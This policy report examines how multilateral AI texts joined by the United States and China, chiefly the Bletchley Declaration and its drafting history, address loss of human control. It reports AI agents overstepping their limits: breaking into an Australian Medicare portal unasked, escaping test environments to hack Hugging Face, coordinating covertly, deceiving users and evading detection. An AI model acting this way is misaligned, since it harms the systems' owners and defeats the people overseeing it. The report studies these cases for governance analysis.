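# AI control risk in multilateral texts joined by the United States and China

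## What counts as a shared text, and what control risk means

Since 2019 the United States and China have both joined multilateral documents on artificial intelligence (AI), including principles of the Group of Twenty (G20), resolutions of the United Nations General Assembly and declarations from international AI summits. Most of the wording concerns economic development, trust and access to technology. A few of the documents address whether humans will keep control of AI, and one, the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as a source of substantial risk. Have the two governments already endorsed wording that says AI may escape human control? Could they reuse that wording in a bilateral acknowledgment, a statement to that effect by the two governments alone?

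The question became practical in September 2026. On 23 September the UN Security Council held its first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned there that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and China's ambassador argued the opposite position, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Three days later, at the end of a summit in Washington, the two governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents. The US government therefore distrusts the kind of forum that produced the existing wording, but its new arrangement with China may need shared wording too. Negotiators like to reuse wording accepted in an earlier document, known as agreed language, because they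 don't have to bargain over it again. One small obstacle already exists. By the White House's account, in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the two leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" where the older documents use "artificial intelligence".

### Control risk

Control risk, or loss of control, is the risk that an AI system acts against its developers' or users' intentions and people cannot reliably correct or stop it. A case from June 2026 fits the first part of that definition well but the second only partly.

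An OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to the Australian government's Medicare Statistics Portal and opened non-public files, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said at a press conference in September (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). An agent is software that carries out tasks by itself on a user's behalf. Albanese said OpenAI had set this one to research public spending on medicines on the internet, and that it gained access while trying various techniques to get the information. The portal holds non-sensitive information, and investigators had found no evidence that the agent reached personal data. OpenAI told the BBC that it learned of the breach only in August, while reviewing "misaligned model activity". It sent its notice to a general government mailbox on 10 September.

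The agent's task was lawful and mundane, and the agent was competent at it, but it used a break-in that nobody had asked for. It is harder to say whether people could have stopped the agent. Nothing in Albanese's account suggests that anyone tried and failed, but people could not have stopped the break-in before they noticed it, and OpenAI did not notice until August.

*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN body of 40 independent experts, gives an official definition close to the one above, in which people can no longer "reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts on its own. The panel was writing about a larger incident. According to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), AI agents hacked Hugging Face, an online platform for open-source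 AI, between May and July 2026, during a test that OpenAI had started. The agents had broken out of their testing environments and coordinated through an unauthorised message board. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, said researchers had long warned of losing control once a system has a goal its makers did not intend, is capable enough to pursue it and works in surroundings that let it. He said all of these conditions had now occurred together outside the laboratory. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not take the uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable.

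Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) dispute this reading in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that the panel turned a failure of corporate oversight into a technical mystery, and so drew attention away from ordinary company liability. They have a point, and the panel partly concedes it, since its own "immediate lesson" is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked. But poor containment explains only how an agent got out, not why it went where nobody had sent it. Hugging Face is also not the only case. By June 2026 a public catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, held 44 cases of agents taking steps clearly against the user's intention, and in 25 of them the agent both overreached and used some deception. A collection of known cases cannot show how often this happens, but it does make carelessness at one company a weak explanation for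 all of them.

The dispute matters for diplomatic wording. A government that shares Tucker and colleagues' view can agree to sentences about company responsibility and human oversight but decline to endorse any sentence about what an AI system might do of its own accord.

Sources also disagree about how severe an event must be to count as loss of control. A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting such events from public information, called the term "poorly defined to date"; on the loosest reading, it covers a chatbot that slips past one of its guardrails. The same paper describes a scale from the safety organisation Apollo Research that runs from "deviation" (harm below the level of national consequences) through "bounded" loss of control (severe damage that is difficult but possible to contain) to "strict" loss of control, which is maximally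 severe and permanent. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes and adopts the definition in the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment led by Bengio. Under that definition, AI systems must be operating outside anyone's control, and regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". This high threshold suits a paper on planning for catastrophes, but it excludes the Medicare case.

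The wide sense is more useful for reading diplomatic texts, because the first thing to establish is whether a government has admitted the possibility in any form. The drawback is that two governments can accept the same phrase when one is thinking of a research agent that looks where it shouldn't and the other of a permanent disaster.

### Misuse, accidents and weapons

Of the related risks, misuse is the easiest to tell apart from control risk. In misuse, the harm starts with a person and the AI does what that person tells it to do, such as writing malware for a criminal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) covers malicious use in its own chapter and puts loss of control under malfunctions, alongside reliability.

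Ordinary accidents are reliability problems. A system that misreads an X-ray or invents a court case has failed at its job. The Medicare agent, by contrast, did its job, but by a method that nobody had approved. In practice the distinction can be unclear, because it may take some work after an incident to establish whether an agent misunderstood an instruction or disregarded it.

Weapons policy causes the most confusion, because diplomats in that field also use the phrase "human control". On 24 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the Security Council that AI must not erode "human control over the use of force", and that the decision to use nuclear weapons must rest with humans alone, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. He is worried about people delegating decisions to machines that they ought to make themselves.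 That principle can rule out even a weapon that obeys its orders perfectly, but it doesn't cover an agent that breaks into a statistics portal. If a government agrees to a sentence on human control of weapons, that is therefore weak evidence that it thinks AI might escape control.

### How a government joins a text

In this report, a shared text is a multilateral document that both governments signed, endorsed, co-sponsored, voted for or let pass by consensus. These forms of assent are listed roughly from strongest to weakest, and they are not equally good evidence of what a government meant.

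A signature means that someone with authority put their name to a fixed wording. Signing a treaty is usually a step toward ratification and legal duties. Signing a political declaration creates no legal duty, but the government cannot easily claim later that it did not know what the text said.

Endorsement of a summit statement is looser. The host circulates a text, and governments agree to be listed beneath it. They accept the statement as a whole, so a delegation interested mainly in the passages on investment may accept a sentence on risk that it would never have written. Reporters often call this signing, as in SiliconANGLE's headline *28 countries sign Bletchley Declaration on AI safety* (2023), but endorsement is the accurate word. The published text, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), carries no signatures and ends with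 a list of "countries represented", including China and the United States. Although that heading literally records attendance, two things show that the listed countries also agreed to the statement. The UK government's press release (2023) described an agreement reached by the leading AI nations, including the United States and China, and a note under the list records that New Zealand "joined the commitment" in October 2024, which implies that the others had already made one. Reporters also used "signing" for the New Delhi Declaration of February 2026. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) describes countries as endorsing it in one paragraph and signing it in the next.

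Co-sponsorship is a United Nations practice in which one state puts forward a draft resolution and others formally add their backing. It arguably ranks above a summit endorsement, since a co-sponsor chooses to back a resolution it could have had without acting. But states often co-sponsor because they support the general subject or want good relations with the state that drafted the resolution, and a single clause deep in the text may have little to do with their decision.

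A vote in favour is a recorded choice, because the delegation could have voted against or abstained. But the vote is on the resolution as a whole, so it does not show which paragraphs the delegation agreed with.

Silence in a consensus is the weakest form of assent. The chair asks whether anyone objects, hears nothing and declares the text adopted. A government's silence shows only that it did not find the text bad enough to block or put to a vote. A few minutes later it may even give an explanation of position, a statement of how it reads the text or which parts it rejects. If that statement disowns the sentence in question, little assent remains. Still, a delegation that finds a sentence intolerable can force a vote, so silence shows that its opposition has some limit.

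None of the texts here is a binding treaty. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations. The New Delhi Declaration, which both the United States and China endorsed, is nonbinding, as Fortune (2026) notes, and it contains no concrete commitments. These texts are useful as evidence of what wording a government was willing to accept on a given date.

### Six grades of control wording

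Control wording is any phrase that bears, even faintly, on whether humans keep control of AI. The scale below sorts such phrases into six grades. It is a reading aid made for this report and has no diplomatic standing. The sample sentences are invented.

| Grade | What the wording names | Invented sample sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No risk | "We will widen access to AI in schools and on farms." |
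| 1 | Risk in general | "AI brings risks as well as benefits, and governments should attend to both." |
| 2 | Misuse by people | "Terrorists may use AI to attack power grids." |
| 3 | Human oversight or responsibility as a safeguard | "A human being must remain answerable for what an AI system does." |
| 4 | AI acting against human intent, as a risk | "Advanced AI systems may pursue aims that their developers never intended." |
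| 5 | Specific behaviours | "AI systems may conceal their actions from evaluators or resist being shut down." |

Each text gets the grade of its highest-graded phrase, even if that phrase is only half a sentence in a long document. The Bletchley phrase is grade 4.

The most important step is from grade 3 to grade 4, where the text explicitly mentions the possibility that an AI system could work against the people in charge of it. Governments can want human oversight without believing this could happen, because they may care about legal liability, discrimination in hiring or the laws of war.

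Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises remarks at the Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026 that show how much the upper grades differ. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, stressed the need to keep advanced AI under meaningful human control, which is grade 3. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, named two major risks, misuse and a loss of control if capabilities outrun developers' ability to control them. The second is grade 4. Bengio described systems that had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection, which is grade 5. All three were invited to brief the Council, and none represented the United States or China.

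The scale grades only wording, so a grade means little unless the reader also knows how each government joined the text. A grade 4 phrase that a government let pass in silence may commit it to less than a grade 3 phrase in a resolution it co-sponsored. A low grade does not prove complacency, since there may have been no reason to mention control in a text on farming or trade.

### The shared texts by date

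These are the main shared texts from 2019 to early 2026. The statements from the AI summits in Seoul (2024) and Paris (2025) are absent because only one of the two governments joined each statement.

- June 2019: G20 AI Principles
- November 2019: Guiding Principles on lethal autonomous weapons systems, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons
- February 2023: Call to Action on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, The Hague
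- September 2023: G20 New Delhi Leaders' Declaration
- November 2023: Bletchley Declaration
- March 2024: UN General Assembly resolution 78/265
- July 2024: UN General Assembly resolution 78/311
- September 2024: Global Digital Compact
- November 2024: G20 Rio de Janeiro Leaders' Declaration
- August 2025: UN General Assembly resolution 79/325
- November 2025: Gyeongju Declaration of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), with the APEC AI Initiative
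- February 2026: New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact

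## The Bletchley Declaration of 2023

The Bletchley Declaration addresses control risk briefly, but more directly than any other text on that list. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to it on the first day of the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. About 150 people from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society took part in the summit, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Most of the Declaration concerns the benefits of AI, the needs of developing countries and plans for further cooperation. Control risk comes up twice, in a paragraph on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) and in another on what developers should do.

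### The frontier paragraph

In the UK government's published text, the paragraph first defines the models it covers as highly capable general-purpose models, plus some narrow systems that could cause harm, if they "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". If "today" means November 2023, when GPT-4 was at the frontier, the definition covers nearly every major model released since, but if it means the time of reading, the definition covers only the leading models at that time.

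The declaration says that "substantial risks may arise from potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating ...". It lists the two risks without ranking them. "May" applies to both, and hardly anyone doubts that people can misuse AI, so the governments were not using the word to single out control risk as doubtful.

The half about control is harder to interpret. In AI research, alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users want, so an alignment problem is one in which the system pursues something else. "Unintended" adds that no person planned it. But the phrase has no actor, only "issues" relating to alignment, so a reader can't tell what an AI system might do. An official unfamiliar with the technical term could take the whole phrase to mean unreliable software. That reading is strained, since "control" would be an odd word for a program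 that gives wrong answers, but a government could fall back on it if it wanted to.

The governments say this is "in part" because the capabilities of these models are "not fully understood" and so are "hard to predict". They name no other causes. Attributing the problem to human ignorance makes the sentence easier to accept, because a government can agree that nobody fully understands these models without believing that a model could have aims of its own. It also makes research the natural remedy, and research is most of what the Declaration offers. The paragraph ends by calling a deeper understanding of the risks "especially urgent", and further down the governments resolve to support an international network of scientific research on frontier safety.

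The next sentence lists cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern, along with disinformation, which AI may amplify. In 2023 these must have looked mainly like areas of misuse. The Medicare and Hugging Face break-ins of 2026 have since shown that cybersecurity is also an area of control risk.

The declaration's most serious warning follows, that "There is potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". This repeats the division in the earlier sentence. Deliberate harm corresponds to misuse, and unintentional harm corresponds at least partly to issues of control. Read together, the two sentences commit the governments to the view that a failure of control could be catastrophic. Readers must infer this, however, because "unintentional" also covers plain accidents and no single sentence contains both "control" and "catastrophic".

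### The second mention and the grade

Three paragraphs later, the governments say that developers of unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, through testing, evaluations and other measures. The governments also "encourage all relevant actors" to be open about their plans to measure, monitor and mitigate harmful capabilities, "in particular to prevent misuse and issues of control".

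"Encourage" is a weak verb, and it applies to openness about plans, so a company that published a poor plan would have done what the governments encouraged. The second mention of issues of control is still useful because it treats them as something developers can work to prevent now, which makes it harder to dismiss the first mention as speculation about a distant future. The second mention omits the words about human intent, so its meaning depends on the earlier sentence.

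The text rates grade 4 on the scale above because it names a failure of AI to follow human intent as a risk separate from misuse. Its reference to "appropriate human oversight", in a list of things that governments need to address, would alone have rated only grade 3. The text does not reach grade 5 because it describes no behaviour. It is a weak example of grade 4 because "issues" and "relating to" soften the claim.

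The Declaration does not mention human extinction or AI taking power from people. It mentions "tools for safety testing" and "appropriate evaluation metrics" but defines no test, and it sets no capability threshold at which anyone must stop. It does not oblige any state to do anything about control. The governments resolve to cooperate and to act "as appropriate", and they allow approaches to differ with national circumstances.

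The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarizes the first day's roundtables in points that Britain discussed with their chairs. Singapore's minister for communications, Josephine Teo, chaired a session on loss of control. Its participants thought that current systems were fairly easy to control and posed no existential risk. They also found too little evidence to rule out that a future system, "if misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled", could pose an existential threat, and they raised the possibility of pausing some frontier development. On the second day, according to a separate UK government account, participants discussed safety "gates" that a model would have to pass before release and an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure, but left these ideas for later summits. Britain published both documents as chair, so neither binds the United States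 or China even politically.

### How the wording changed

Britain led the drafting and circulated a draft to the countries attending. Bloomberg obtained a version dated 16 October 2023, and Milligan and Deutsch (2023) quoted several passages from it in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*. The National's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit set to highlight risk of catastrophic harm* (2023) included the same sentence on control. The final text is consistently softer than these excerpts.

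| Subject | Draft of 16 October | Text of 1 November |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the two risks | "The most significant of these risks arise from" them | "Substantial risks may arise from" them |
| Control | "AI systems may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| Severe harm | From "the most dangerous capabilities" | From "the most significant capabilities" |
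| Systems whose developers bear special responsibility | "unusually powerful and potentially dangerous" | "unusually powerful and potentially harmful" |
| Evaluation | "clear evaluation metrics" | "appropriate evaluation metrics" |

The second row shows the important change. The draft describes AI systems gaining influence and reducing human control, which is grade 5 wording. The final text replaces the AI systems with an abstract noun. It also drops the claim that misuse and control were the most significant frontier risks, but keeps the word "catastrophic".

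A small detail suggests that the drafters edited the old sentence rather than writing a new one. The draft ends with the ungainly clause "these issues are in part because those capabilities are not fully understood", and the Declaration keeps that clause as a separate sentence. The phrase about human intent is therefore where the phrase about AI systems seeking influence used to be. This is the best evidence that "issues of control" was about more than unreliable software, but it is evidence only about the drafters. A government that agreed only to the final text can fairly say that it never accepted the earlier one.

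Milligan and Deutsch reported that British officials aimed to settle the wording by 25 October and that, according to a person familiar with the matter, a final version was close. The change therefore came after 16 October, probably within about nine days. Neither the reporting on the draft nor the later account by Britain's chief negotiator identifies who asked for it. The timing fits others as well as it fits China, an obvious candidate. In *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer, but it's a solid start*, Meyer (2023) mentions a flurry of lobbying before the summit. The British drafters may also have decided on their own that a sentence about AI "seeking" influence went further than the science supported. The European Commission is a less likely source, since Bloomberg reported that it wanted the agreed approach to cover loss of control over advanced systems.

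The concessions the governments exchanged are just as uncertain. The final text has passages that suit particular delegations: support for "development-orientated" policies and for closing the digital divide, respect for national circumstances, and a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. The first matches what China asked for at the summit, but Brazil, India, Kenya and several others had the same interest in it. Bloomberg quoted only parts of the draft, so these passages may have been there from the start. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, launched on 18 October, does not appear in the Declaration, though the British chair's summary includes it among examples that participants mentioned.

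### The dispute over inviting China

British politicians disagreed publicly about whether China should attend the summit. Henshall and Gordon (2023) report in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* that Liz Truss, Rishi Sunak's predecessor as prime minister, criticised him for inviting China. Sunak replied that no strategy for AI could be serious without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. The deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, welcomed China's attendance but said that it "might not be appropriate for China to join" some sessions among like-minded countries, according to Meyer.

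Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who negotiated as Sunak's "sherpa", or personal representative, later described the preparations in the ChinaTalk interview *Matt Clifford*. He and some of his team had travelled to Beijing for talks, where he found that they were "pushing on an open door". People there wanted to discuss much the same risks as those raised on Western AI safety forums. At the Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute, the presentation covered "autonomous replication", meaning AI systems that copy themselves without human help. Chinese experts were therefore very familiar with control risk. If Beijing did ask for softer wording, unfamiliarity with the idea is unlikely to be the reason. However, Clifford was describing experts and officials who had agreed to meet him, and they may not have been the people who cleared the text.

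Clifford also explained why the result was modest. The summit had a global layer, which the British expected from the outset to be "thin", and a thicker one among Western countries. The Declaration belonged to the global layer. He thought China was willing to join because in late 2023 it felt far behind in AI and American export controls seemed to be working. He said that agreeing on the same text might have been impossible even by the following May. He valued the Declaration for having "captured something in writing" during that period, which could be useful later, when the balance of power was less certain.

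On this account, China's assent reflected its position at the time as well as its view of the risk. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, suggested to Henshall and Gordon a related motive, that taking part in safety discussions could give Beijing time to work on its own AI. A government that is behind in AI can also be worried about it, so neither motive makes the wording insincere. But both suggest that China might be less willing to repeat the wording once it feels strong.

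### Who spoke for the two governments

China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology. The United States sent Gina Raimondo, the secretary of commerce and a cabinet member, who shared the stage with Wu at the opening session on 1 November. Allen (2023) had announced in *Statement by Press Secretary to the Vice President Kirsten Allen* that Vice President Kamala Harris would represent the United States on the second day. The American delegation was therefore much more senior than the Chinese one. The difference is weak evidence about the text, because a vice minister would not have committed China to it without approval from more senior officials.

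Raimondo named the same two dangers as the Declaration, in similar but plainer words. In *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023* (Raimondo, 2023), she attributed the dangers of the most advanced AI both to misuse and to "risks these systems may not operate as we intend". This shows that the American representative understood the second danger as a separate problem and was willing to mention it in her own voice. Her wording is milder than the draft, and "not operate as we intend" could also describe an ordinary fault. When discussing what other countries should do, she spoke only of preventing misuse and keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands.

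Wu's words were closer to grade 3. "We should ensure that AI always remains under human control," he told the opening session, according to a Reuters report carried in RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023). This implies that AI might not remain under control, and "always" suggests a concern with what AI may become, but Wu named no way in which control could fail. He also called for a risk-based system of testing and assessment. Hall and Ray (2023), in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, report that he called for collaboration against the "potential unintended harms" of frontier models, which is closer to the Declaration.

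Wu also defended the open release of AI models and said that all nations had the right to develop and use AI. Drexel took the second remark to refer to American restrictions on chip exports, which Washington had tightened on 17 October, the day after the date on the leaked draft. According to Hall and Ray, Wu attended closed-door meetings of government leaders on the second day, despite what Dowden had said, and the organisers did not acknowledge this at the time. Wendy Hall had just joined the UN's advisory body on AI.

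Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired the first day's roundtable on unpredictable advances in AI. According to the UK government's summary, AI systems will continue to surprise people in ways that their creators have not necessarily "predicted or intended". Zeng, a scientist, did not speak for Beijing, and Britain published the summary after discussing its points with him, so it is weak evidence of any Chinese position. But it does show that participants discussed the reasoning behind the frontier paragraph in a session with a Chinese chair.

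### The missing Chinese version

Beijing does not appear to have published an official Chinese translation of the Declaration. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023), the state news agency's English report on the opening day, covers Wu's speech, China's governance initiative and the delegation's appeals on behalf of developing countries. It does not mention that China had agreed to a joint text, which included a sentence on issues of control. The agency may have filed the story too early, or its editors may have preferred to feature a Chinese initiative over a British one.

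Without a Chinese translation, nobody can cite Beijing's own wording for "alignment" and "control". Chinese AI researchers have a standard term for "alignment", *duiqi*, which literally means lining things up and would puzzle a general reader much as the English does. A translator could instead write that AI should "conform to" human intentions, but that would lose the link to the technical problem. "Control" is even harder to translate. *Kongzhi* is the ordinary word for control over something, but Chinese policy documents often use *guankong*, which means management and control by an authority. Xinhua reported that the delegation urged countries to "strengthen technology risk management and control", probably a translation of *guankong*. A Chinese text that used *guankong* in the key sentence would be about how well governments supervise the technology, and could lose the idea of a system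 escaping its operators' control.

China agreed to the English text, and its officials could surely read it, but a government can more easily be vague about a phrase it has never had to put into its own language.

### Reception

Sunak (2023) presented the Declaration as a breakthrough in his closing speech, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*. He said that the summit had analysed risks up to and including "losing control of AI completely", and that every country there had signed the first international statement about the nature of all those risks. He added that some people had told him not to invite China and others that he would never get an agreement with it, and that both were wrong. He was right that an agreement with China was possible, but his description of the Declaration went further than its text, which does not mention a complete loss of control.

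Some specialists in AI risk also welcomed the declaration. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI research programme at the University of Cambridge, saw an international consensus that frontier systems could cause catastrophic harm unless safety became a priority. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023), he took the list of countries as a sign of "far more room for agreement than is often perceived". A post on a forum for effective altruists, *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, directed readers worried about existential risk to the frontier paragraph. Yet Ó hÉigeartaigh remarked that key aspects of alignment "remain under-defined". If researchers had not settled what alignment meant, governments that agreed to it had not committed themselves to anything very precise.

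Many others thought the whole document was vague. *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit*, a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, called it a jumble of "commonplace platitudes". In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Bletchley Declaration*, a collection of comments for journalists, Robert Trager of the University of Oxford noted that the governments had only "encouraged" companies to be transparent. He concluded that the governments were continuing with voluntary regulation, which he thought was very likely to be insufficient. He added that President Biden's executive order of the same week already went further because it used existing law to create binding requirements.

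The strongest evidence that the Declaration is vague is in the same collection, where two professors read the same few paragraphs in opposite ways. Anthony Cohn of the University of Leeds thought that the Declaration concentrated on distant risks from artificial general intelligence rather than more urgent ones such as deepfakes in elections. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London welcomed it because the focus had moved away from existential risks "inspired" by science fiction. Officials in Washington and Beijing could have differed just as widely about what they had agreed to.

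Cohn's complaint was a common one. Scoop's *Rishi Sunak's AI Pitch* quotes critics for whom the harms of AI were already "felt in the here and now", through automated dismissals, biased lending decisions and police surveillance. Elena Simperl of King's College London objected to the emphasis on frontier models when older systems had been doing documented harm for years. The declaration partly addresses this objection, since the paragraph before the one on frontier AI lists fairness, bias, privacy and human rights among the issues governments need to address. Participants at the summit also said that work on one kind of risk did not rule out work on another. Stuart Armstrong of the company Aligned AI offered a better reply, that today's harms are a preview of later ones because in both cases an AI system does something people did not want. His reply works for a biased lending model but not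 for police surveillance, where the system may be doing just what the police want.

Hall and Ray suspected that "nebulous long-term risks" attracted 27 countries because disinformation, copyright and threats to democracy were too divisive. Jordan Schneider, who interviewed Clifford for ChinaTalk, similarly suggested that it is not hard to get people to call a new technology a big deal, and Clifford granted that this was fair. If agreeing on control risk was that easy, the agreement is weak evidence of what the two governments believed. However, the drafting history counts against the simplest version of this argument. Somebody had the control sentence weakened in the last two weeks, which would be odd if the wording did not matter. The final wording may have been easy to accept because the contentious part had already been removed.

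Observers of relations between the two powers also disagreed. Sim reported in *AI deal shows China and US can work together on tech regulation* that this was the first international agreement both had signed since 2018, when they joined a pact on fishing in the Arctic. That overstates its novelty, since both had endorsed the call to action on military AI in The Hague nine months before. Richard Ghiasy of the Leiden Asia Centre told Sim that the development was "very significant". Drexel, however, told Henshall and Gordon that anyone who saw the two countries coming together was overlooking the wider relationship, because Washington had declared "something close to economic war" on Chinese AI. Trager was less impressed by the Declaration's contents but more hopeful about the relationship. He pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons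 in 1968 while on bad terms. The comparison suggests that rivals can cooperate on narrow issues, but the 1968 treaty specified each party's obligations, while the Declaration gives neither government a task that the other could check.

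## The summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

After Bletchley, governments held three more summits in the series, in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. China did not join the Seoul ministers' statement, the United States did not join the Paris statement, and both endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The Bletchley drafters had dropped a sentence about AI systems seeking influence before the two countries agreed to the text. The later summits allow a rough test of whether the need for both to agree weakens wording on AI control. If it does, the wording should be stronger when one of them is absent and weaker when both join.

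### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit. Leaders met online on 21 May, and digital ministers met in person the next day. The hosts invited China only to the ministers' meeting, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, a commentary from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

The AI Seoul Summit's control wording is in the ministers' text, the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The ministers recognised that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight" through "safeguard circumvention, manipulation and deception, or autonomous replication and adaptation" without explicit human permission. The statement rates grade 5 because it names specific behaviours.

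The word "propensity" is important here because it refers to what a model tends to do. A capability is something a model can do, perhaps only because a person tells it to, so a sentence about capability alone could be another sentence about misuse. In the next sentence, the ministers acknowledged "the necessity of preventing the misuse or misalignment" of highly capable agents. On alignment, the governments at Bletchley had referred only to "issues".

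The ministers wrote cautiously that the risks "could" arise from a "potential" capability, and they wanted more empirical data. But they put evasion of oversight in the same category of severe risk as models that help terrorists obtain chemical or biological weapons. They also planned to identify thresholds at which such risks would become severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

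According to the statement's opening, 27 countries, including the United States, and the European Union agreed to it. China took part in the meeting but is not listed. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024) lists China among the governments at the ministers' sessions but not among the adopters. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) likewise reported that China was present but "not part of the agreements". Neither account records what the Chinese delegation said at the meeting or why China did not join the statement.

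The subject itself was probably not the obstacle. A review of 2024 in the newsletter *AI Safety in China* (Concordia AI, 2025) noted that Premier Li Qiang had called human control over AI a red line that January. In July, Xinhua published an article on the risk that AI agents might deceive people, subvert safety measures and escape human control, which is close to the Seoul list. In September, a Chinese standards committee included loss of control in its AI safety framework. One Chinese company, Zhipu AI, signed the safety commitments that AI developers made at the Seoul summit. These examples show that Chinese officials were willing to have the idea published, but they don't prove that Beijing would have accepted the same words in a document that Britain and South Korea had drafted.

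China may have found other parts of the statement harder to accept. The ministers planned to share evaluation datasets and develop testing guidelines through their AI safety institutes, and China had no national institute at the time. China might also have seen little reason to endorse the results of a summit that had invited it for only one of two days. Or, as Clifford suspected, the opportunity for a common text may have passed. These explanations are guesses, and more than one may be true.

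### Paris, February 2025

In Paris, the United States and China reversed their positions from Seoul. RTHK (2025) reported that China and around 60 other countries signed the final statement, while the United States and Britain did not. China Daily (2025) counted 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union as signatories. HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gave a later count of 64, including the Vatican.

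China sent Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, who was considerably more senior than its representative at Bletchley. Zhang said China was willing to work with other countries to safeguard security and share the achievements of AI. Vice President J.D. Vance represented the United States and gave a speech, but his government refused to sign.

A note at the top of the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) limits it to civil uses of AI. Among their priorities, the signatories list making AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", without saying what it should be safe from. They also commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their work on safety and commit to keep addressing the risks AI poses to the integrity of information.

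That last phrase identifies a risk, though a vague one, so the statement gets grade 1. A generous reader might give it grade 2, since false information usually starts with people. Either way, the control wording is gone. The statement does not mention frontier models, human oversight, AI acting against human intent, or the thresholds that the ministers in Seoul had hoped to have ready.

China's participation does not explain this. *AI Safety in China #19* (Concordia AI, 2025) reports that leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association while in Paris. The day after the summit, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun insisted that China takes AI safety and security seriously (Global Times, *China opposes drawing lines along ideological differences*, 2025). Such remarks are easy for a government to make, but a delegation that wanted to keep safety out of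 the discussion would probably not have made them.

The United States' influence on the wording is harder to establish. The Council of the European Union (2025) sent the statement to national delegations on 7 February, three days before the summit opened, as the text "to be adopted" in Paris, so the wording was largely settled before Vance spoke. The United States did not sign, but the French drafters may have softened earlier versions in the hope that it would.

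### New Delhi, February 2026

The New Delhi Declaration is the first summit text since Bletchley that both the United States and China joined. India released it on 21 February 2026, at the end of a summit with delegates from over 100 countries.

The "Secure and Trusted AI" section of the AI Impact Summit (2026) text has two short paragraphs. In the first, the governments call secure, trustworthy and robust AI "foundational to building trust and maximizing societal and economic benefits". They recognise the importance of security in AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions, and policy frameworks that enable innovation. In the second, they recognise a Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary collection of tools, benchmarks and best practices.

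No wording about control remains in this part of the declaration or in any other. The words "risk", "safety", "misuse", "oversight", "control" and "frontier" do not appear in it, while "voluntary" appears ten times. The declaration receives a grade of 0.

In the New Delhi text, the governments come closest to a warning when they note that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". At Bletchley they had used nearly the same wording about "potential risks" and had called the task "especially urgent". The Indian drafters may have adapted the Bletchley sentence, replacing "risks" with "security aspects" and "especially urgent" with "important", but the phrase is common enough in such documents that the resemblance could be a coincidence.

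This wording was chosen before the delegations arrived. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft that the Council's secretariat circulated on 10 February, has the same security passage word for word. The rest of the draft differs from the final text in little more than grammar and spelling. The cover note describes the draft as "revised", so there was at least one earlier version, which may have contained something stronger.

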